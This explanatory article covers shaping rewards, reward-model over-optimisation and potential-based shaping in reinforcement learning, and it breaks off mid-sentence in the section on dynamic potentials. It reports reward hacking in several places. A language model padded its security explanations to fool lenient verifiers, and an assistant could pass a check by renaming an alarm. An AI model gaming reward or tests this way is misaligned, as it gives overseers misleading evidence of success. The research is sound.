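# Bounded shaping rewards anchored by a terminal task reward: how they limit proxy over-optimisation in reinforcement learning

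## What are terminal rewards, shaping rewards and proxies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Many tasks have only one natural reward, called the terminal reward, which arrives at the end and is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The terminal reward is easy to state but hard to learn from, so designers often add a shaping reward, which is extra reward along the way for signs of progress. These signs are only proxies for success, and a system trained hard enough on them can collect the extra reward without completing the task. Designers therefore try to bound the shaping reward, keeping it small and subordinate to the terminal one.

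A small task from *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language models that use software tools, illustrates these terms. A user asks an assistant to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two other alarms, labelled Gym and Work. Three short programs then check whether the wake-up alarm has the right time, whether Gym is off, and whether Work is off. All three checks fail at the start, and an attempt succeeds only if all three pass at the end. Suppose attempt A reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete, attempt B changes the time and switches off Gym but leaves Work on, and attempt C does everything. The terminal reward is 0 for A and B, and 1 for C.

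### States, policies and returns

The learning system, or agent, is always in some state and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. When the model also uses tools, researchers often count in turns, where one turn is a message from the model, the tool call it contains and the tool's reply. The state then also includes the environment, which here means the actual settings of the three alarms.

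The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps late counts for about 0.36. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, so that a success counts the same however long it took. A lower value would favour short attempts, which the designer may or may not want.

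A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. In the alarm task, the value should be higher once the wake-up alarm is right and Gym is off than at the start, because less can still go wrong. The agent isn't given this function, so if a training method needs it, a second model usually has to learn it from experience, and its estimates can be poor.

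### How an advantage drives the update

Most current reinforcement learning of language models uses policy gradients. The method runs the policy, then changes the model's parameters to make good actions more probable and bad ones less so. If every attempt at an easy task earns 1, a reward of 1 is no reason to favour one attempt over another. The update therefore weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action did than a reference value. A positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero leaves it unchanged.

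In the older approach, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known example, the reference value comes from a learned value function. That means training and storing a second model about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the attempts serve as one another's yardstick. For a group of G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

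Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose eight attempts produce one success. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of roughly +2.6 and each of the seven failures about −0.38. Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage, whether the token mattered or not.

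The original method also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the policy for behaving differently from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In PPO-style training, its usual purpose is to limit over-optimisation of a learned reward, because it offsets high scores that the policy can reach only by writing text the original model would be very unlikely to produce. *DeepSeekMath* moves the penalty from the reward to the training objective, which leaves the advantage formula unchanged. Newer recipes for tool-using agents often omit the penalty, including those of Ma and colleagues and of *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains agents on long computing tasks. Both still limit how far the policy can move in a single update,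 but many small updates can add up to a large change. Without a penalty on the total change, training depends more on the reward being right.

### Why a terminal reward alone teaches slowly

If every attempt in a group fails, the GRPO formula provides no information about the task for training. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the computation used to run the attempts is wasted. This would happen if attempts A and B formed a group of two.

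If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu and colleagues calculate that, with eight attempts per group, a model that solves a task one time in twenty fails every attempt in 66% of groups. For a model that succeeds one time in a hundred, the figure is 92%. Doubling the group size to sixteen still leaves the first model with 44% all-fail groups. With 64 attempts, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, that share falls to about 4%, but the second model still wastes more than half its groups.

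Real training sets are somewhat worse than this suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model solves half its tasks one time in ten and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also one in twenty, but all eight attempts fail in about 72% of its groups.

On easy tasks, every attempt in a group may succeed, which also produces identical rewards. The full share of silent groups is therefore p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted groups with identical rewards in a standard run on a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per group, and found them in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. This count includes both all-fail and all-success groups, so it does not show that the problems were too hard. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026),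 which proposes a rival to GRPO, reports that roughly 90% of groups were all-fail at the start of a run with rare rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of silent groups from the first step, since learning can stop while the other charts look healthy.

Hu and colleagues ran 24 groups of eight attempts at a data-cleaning task, half with an untrained model and half with a trained one. All 192 attempts earned a terminal reward of 0. Some had barely begun to build the required database, others had built most of it, and at least one had built all of it but ran out of room before submitting. The terminal reward did not distinguish between any of these attempts. Because this is only one type of task, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

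One common remedy is to discard silent groups and sample new ones. This wastes little when they are rare, but on long tasks, where an untrained model may succeed one time in ten or less, it discards most of the batch. Silent groups can also be useful. *Target Policy Optimization* found that removing them from GRPO training made results substantially worse. When training passes over the same attempts several times, a KL penalty still acts on the silent groups and can pull the policy back after too large an update, although this doesn't teach it the task. PPO has a milder version of the same problem, because a value function fitted to returns that are nearly all 0 predicts nearly 0 everywhere, and the advantages shrink.

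Even when a group includes a success, the reward doesn't distinguish between the failed attempts. If A, B and C are in the same group, C gets a positive advantage, while A and B get the same negative one, although B was one switch away from finishing. Ma and colleagues point out a further problem within each attempt, which is that every turn gets the same credit. The turn in which C only reads the alarm list gets as much as the turn in which it sets the alarm to 06:00.

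### Shaping, and where the extra signal comes from

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl a small wooden ball with its beak. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the trainer rewards rough approximations to the desired behaviour by hand, then asks for closer and closer ones. The term first appeared in print in a 1951 article by Skinner. A year later he demonstrated the technique for a magazine by getting a Dalmatian to run up a wall within twenty minutes. He had taped stripes to the wall to judge how high the dog was jumping, and Peterson suspects that the dog ended up jumping at the stripes.

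Reinforcement learning borrowed the idea in a simplified form. An animal trainer stops paying for the early approximations as the animal improves. A machine-learning designer more often writes down one formula for progress and adds it to the original reward, as *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes. With a weight on the added part, the general form is

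total reward = terminal reward + λ × shaping reward

The shaping weight λ sets how much the extra signal counts. Hu and colleagues use 0.25 and Ma and colleagues use 0.5. Both set the shaping reward for a turn to the change in measured progress during that turn, which is close to potential-based shaping. Attempts A and B now receive different totals, so a group that contains only failures can provide a learning signal again. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which trains a model to change a conversation partner's mind, gives one measure of the effect. With λ at 0, 21% of groups were dead. With λ at 0.5, only 10.3% were, and the shaping term gave 83% of those dead groups a usable advantage.

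Executable checks can measure progress. Ma and colleagues rerun the three alarm checks after every turn instead of only at the end. Reading the list changes no alarm and earns no reward, while switching off the Gym alarm makes one more check pass. This signal is hard to fake because the agent has to change the environment to get it. However, the trainer needs access to intermediate states, and the task has to break into parts that a program can test.

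Where no such program exists, designers use a learned model, such as a value function or a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of reasoning or of an agent's work. A learned model can grade a half-finished mathematical argument that no simple check could. Its score is an estimate, though, and can contain errors that the policy will learn to exploit during training.

The oldest source of shaping rewards is a hand-written rule. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, rewards an instruction-following agent for moving closer to its goal. Such rules are easy to apply, but someone has to rewrite them for each new environment, and a careless rule can change which policies are best. The same paper gives an extreme example in which the shaping term is the negative of the original reward, so the total is always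 0 and every policy is equally good. A more ordinary mistake would be to reward an agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal in a building where the route first leads away from it.

### Proxies, and two meanings of "bounded"

A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Every shaping reward is a proxy, even a carefully checked one. For example, Ma and colleagues weight the alarm checks equally, but a user who oversleeps would probably not consider the wake-up time and the Gym alarm equally important. Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the measure without doing what the designer intended, as when an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect the same items repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Over-optimisation is the broader problem of training on a proxy past the point where further gains in it worsen the real outcome. Yang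 and colleagues argue that shaping and hacking occur together, since each added component gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, while a sparse reward offers fewer.

The terminal reward can still be gamed, because it is also a measurement and is only as trustworthy as the final test. If the test for "Work is off" checked only that no active alarm had that name, an assistant could pass by renaming the alarm and leaving it on. A better shaping reward would not fix that flaw in the test.

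People use "bounded reward" for two different arrangements. In the first, the designer trusts the terminal reward and adds a limited extra term to it. In the persuasion study, for example, the weighted shaping term sums to between −λ and +λ, however long the conversation runs. In the second, the designer has no trusted terminal reward, only a learned score, such as the rating that a model trained on human preferences gives a chatbot's answers. The designer caps or flattens that score so that extreme values no longer increase the reward.

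With a trusted terminal reward, a small enough shaping term can ensure that no failed attempt outscores a successful one. This is anchoring, and a designer can verify it by arithmetic before training starts. A bounded proxy used without a terminal reward lacks this guarantee. The bound limits how much the policy can gain by driving the score to extremes, but a bad answer that the reward model overrates can still outscore a good one within the permitted range.

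## When does maximising a proxy make the real outcome worse?

A reward model that overrates a few bad answers does no harm until the policy starts producing them, so the damage depends on how strongly training optimises the policy for the model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, was the first careful measurement of this effect. The researchers replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, because human ratings at the scale they needed would have cost too much, and treated its scores as the true reward. They then used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

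They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fit the gold score:

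best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting quality at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, and beyond this point the policy is worse than it was before training.

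Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation reduced the real reward more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The real reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

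Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This finding may depend on the training settings used.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of each gain that is real equals

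variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

When the proxy's error has the same variance as the real outcome, half of every gain in the proxy is real, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the real outcome mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

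These experiments measure disagreement between two models, and the gold model can be wrong about what people want. Still, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

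The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy knows about them only through M pairwise comparisons. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, then

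gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term depends on how many relevant answers the comparisons contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the initial policy does not raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only about 2.3 nats. Doubling the ceiling reached with a thousand relevant comparisons would take roughly a trillion.

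Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. It levels off at a ceiling, so it explains why gains stop but not why the real outcome gets worse.

### Why few proxies are safe to maximise

A fall is possible whenever the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this the definition of a hackable pair of rewards. Writing J for expected return, the pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

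J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't raise the proxy by switching to a set of rooms with a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much to the owner.

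A proxy that rewards every room can still favour the worse outcome. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 from the proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, even though their true values are 2.5 and 3.

Even the safe case stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose a robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom gives it 0.5 on average, which is also its true value. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a true value of 1 but gets 0 from the proxy, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

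Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. Over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the proxy and true returns are both linear in those frequencies. If they increase in even slightly different directions, some change in policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such changes exist even among policies that come close to maximising the proxy.

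A terminal reward plus a shaping reward is itself a proxy for the terminal reward, so the theorem applies to it. Unless the shaping term preserves the ranking of policies, some change of policy will raise the total reward and lower the success rate. But this standard is very strict, because the definition also counts excellent behaviour that the proxy scores badly and that training would be unlikely to find anyway. A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice, depending on the path that training takes.

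### Where the true return turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied that path in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their explanation uses the same action frequencies. The frequencies a policy can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true return fastest, the true return rises too until the path hits a face. The policy must then move along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true return.

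A toy example shows how maximising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. A model's answer contains an amount x of correct content and an amount y of padding, each between 0 and 1. The true reward is x − 0.3y, while the proxy is x + 0.3y. Starting from zero, steepest ascent on the proxy increases both quantities until x = 1 and y = 0.3, where the true reward is 0.91. After that, only padding can increase. By the time y reaches 1, the proxy has risen from 1.09 to 1.3 and the true reward has fallen to 0.7. The proxy rewards padding throughout, but the true reward falls only once content can no longer increase to offset it.

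Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, and collected 30,400 data points. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. A drop was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer picks an angle θ that is at least as large as the real one, and stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the steepness of the proxy. In the toy case the angle is about 33 degrees, which gives a threshold of about 0.57. The gain per unit of distance is 1.04 before the path hits the limit on content and 0.3 afterwards, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee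 also fails if the designer's guess at θ is too low.

### Correlation under a base policy

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy "hackable" doesn't distinguish a sensible one from a silly one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxies and hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

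In one traffic simulation, the true goal is to cut total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which let cars already on the motorway move freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

This definition leads to a guarantee. With gains measured against the base policy, and σ for each reward's standard deviation under that policy,

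true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the states and actions that the new policy visits differ from those of the base policy. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy almost never does. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the formula guarantees a real improvement only when the proxy improves by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

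Penalising this divergence worked well in the traffic simulation. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 for the policy trained on speed alone and −1.15 with the penalty. Training directly on the true reward gave −0.93. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the usual KL penalty on individual actions did no better than the base policy, because small changes in each dose can add up to very different glucose levels. Penalising the change in visited states and actions helped. For single chatbot replies, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visited states and actions, and the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty only slightly.

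These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer usually can't measure true reward. Still, the definition describes a common mistake. A designer who checks a progress measure against early attempts learns how well it tracks success in the situations those attempts reached, but training may lead to different situations.

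### Heavy tails, and what a bound removes

A KL penalty relies on the idea that a policy close to its starting point can't go far wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for some proxies, such a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward without any increase in real value. They treat the proxy as real value plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

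Their construction starts with the base policy and changes only one thing. Outcomes with a proxy score above some high threshold t now occur with probability c/t, for any constant c. Each of them is worth more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

where P is the probability under the base policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t increases.

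Suppose the base policy produces proxy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. At t = 1,000, the new policy produces such scores in 1% of attempts, compared with one in a billion for the base policy. The average score rises by more than 10, while the KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the base probability were e^(−t) instead, the same change at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of almost 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the new policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy most of the time, so the average real value hardly changes as long as real value is light-tailed.

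Light-tailed errors are much safer if they are independent of real value. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty then increases the real value of the best policy without limit, provided real value itself has no upper limit. Without independence, this result can fail. In one of their counterexamples, real value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except for middling answers (those within one standard deviation of the mean), which it scores with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to overrated middling answers. Selecting ever more strictly on the proxy therefore brings the average real value back to 0.

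The two open reward models tested looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was somewhat ambiguous. An automated attack also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input in 1% of its replies would gain less than 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falls that OpenAI measured, and errors that depend on the quality of the answer are a more likely cause.

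A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, so a small change in the policy can raise the average reward only slightly. If all rewards lie in an interval of length B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain from a KL divergence of K to B√(K/2). At 0.02 nats, the average can rise by at most a tenth of B. But capping the reward can cause harm when extreme outcomes matter. If a share-trading program's profits and losses stop counting beyond a limit, a ruinous loss is penalised no more than a loss at the limit.

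A bounded reward can still score a useless answer above a good one. Suppose the useless answer scores 1, the good answer scores 0.9, and the base policy writes the useless one once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that always writes the useless answer has a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats from the base policy, which is less than that of best-of-60,000 sampling. If the reward's range has width B, a KL penalty of weight β keeps any answer from becoming more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. When β is small, this limit is too loose to prevent the policy from switching to the useless answer.

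### Training against faulty verifiers

Errors of this kind are hard to study because the true reward is usually unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it exactly. The task is to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and any prior violations, which give 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check them all and list every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the others are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The exact reward, which is at most 1, is high if an explanation cites the features in such a reason and leaves out irrelevant ones.

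The researchers then built seven kinds of degraded verifier. A verifier checks an answer and returns the reward. They audited each one on prepared explanations, without doing any training. *Selection error* is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. The *signed gap* is the verifier's average score minus the average true score, so a positive gap means the verifier's scores are too high on average.

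A 4-billion-parameter language model was then trained for 150 steps against each verifier. Its true reward on held-out rules started at 0.731. A silent step is one in which all the explanations scored the same. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Signed gap | Silent steps | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
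| Sufficiency | No cost for irrelevant features, if those cited settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Credit for covering a reason, no cost for extras | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | No check of the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Random errors in reading each feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, more often | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
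| Noise, 30% | The same, more often still | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | No distinction between related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model as judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features when trained with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. Citing every feature is always enough to determine the decision, so under the sufficiency verifier the model went from citing five or six features to about eight. One explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered, and got a perfect score. On unseen rules, the first sufficiency run ended with a proxy score of 0.940 and a true reward of 0.667.

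Nearly every explanation contained the right verdict, so the outcome-only verifier gave no training signal on 137 of the 150 steps. Noise produced a signal at every step but made it less useful. Noise also did more damage under an earlier training recipe with no cap on update size, where the run with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083.

Errors in the reward's level did surprisingly little harm. The verifier with outdated rules scored the two models trained on it more than 0.3 too low, yet they did about as well as the models trained on the exact reward. An error that lowers every score in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged.

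Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to exact training, as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that were not silent

Here β is a fitted slope, 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic verifiers seem to be worse because they reward a specific bad habit the model can learn, whereas pessimistic ones mostly withhold reward for good work. The researchers advise erring on the pessimistic side when there is a choice. They fitted the formula after the runs had finished, and it predicts only about half the damage from the outcome-only verifier.

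Ten further comparisons with different software and models reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Optimistic verifiers again had the steeper slope. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it. All the models were small, and the main experiments used one family of artificial rules.

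The model also padded its answers on five real security policies it had never seen, citing nearly every relevant feature along with many irrelevant ones. It still had the highest overall score of the six models tested because the scoring formula happened to favour long lists on those policies, but its lead was not statistically clear.

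## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected more reward each time the circle took it towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

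*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and the goal at the end. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so a round trip between two neighbouring positions earns 1. Without discounting, an agent can earn unlimited reward by going back and forth, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

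Now suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the bonus is the change in potential. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back gives −4. The round trip therefore totals −2, the same as with no bonus. The agent still gets feedback on every move, but it can't gain reward by moving back and forth.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for any task and any potential. If Φ assigns a fixed number to each state, the shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

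F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, provided that γ is the task's own discount factor. When γ is 1, as in most language model training, F is the change in potential.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) does for the general case:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

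Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the attempt goes on forever, the last term shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the attempt ends, the last term is zero because the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt starts, and no policy can affect that.

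Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Potential-based shaping is one of the rare cases allowed by Skalse and colleagues' theorem in which the proxy ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of shaping reward, apart from rescaling the original reward, will make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Suppose there is no discounting, and two routes between the same two states give different amounts of shaping reward. Someone could then build a task in which the real reward is slightly higher on the route with less shaping reward, and the shaped agent would take the other route.

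Other forms of shaping reward can be safe under extra assumptions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several, including one that adds an arbitrary bonus and then subtracts all of it before the attempt ends.

### The end of the attempt

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. Grzes (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy can change if episodes end in states with different potentials. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode avoids this.

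Suppose the potential is the share of a route that an agent has covered, and γ is 1. After covering 0.8 of the route, the agent can stop, which ends the attempt without success. It can also try a jump that reaches the goal with probability 0.3, for a reward of 1, and otherwise returns it to the start and ends the attempt. Jumping is better because stopping never succeeds. But if the potential of the final state counts, stopping is worth 0.8, while jumping is worth 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6.

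When training language models under the zero rule, exact potential-based shaping can help only if the method gives separate credit to separate steps. In the alarm task, suppose the potential is the share of checks that pass. Attempt B, which fixes two of the three alarms, gains 2/3 along the way and loses it all on its last turn. Its shaping rewards add up to 0, the same as for attempt A, which changed nothing. A method that compares only the total rewards of whole attempts, as basic GRPO does, therefore learns nothing more from a group in which every attempt fails than it would without shaping. Some designers deliberately keep a non-zero final potential and give up the guarantee, as in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023).

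### A potential is a starting guess

The theorem allows any potential, but some are far more useful than others. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the difference using Q-learning. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning keeps a table of these estimates. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

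Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its entries for each state s start at Φ(s). For the first learner, the error that drives the update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's error is identical because its table contains the same two potentials. Given the same experiences, the two tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses by comparing actions behaves identically in both learners.

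Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with a guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. The equivalence is exact when the value estimates are stored in a table. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

The best potential Φ(s) is the return that an optimal policy would get from s. With this potential, the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is zero. The best action then has an expected immediate reward of zero, and every worse action has an expected immediate reward below zero, so the agent no longer needs to look beyond the next step. Even a rough estimate can capture some of this benefit. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 experiments in which each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time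 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves left, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

Wiewiora notes that if Q-values start too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high, the time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments, because the agent tries another action whenever one falls short of its estimate.

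### Potentials that change during training

A designer who doesn't know the value of each state may want to learn the potential while the agent trains. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to this case. If Φₜ is the potential in use at time t, the shaping reward becomes

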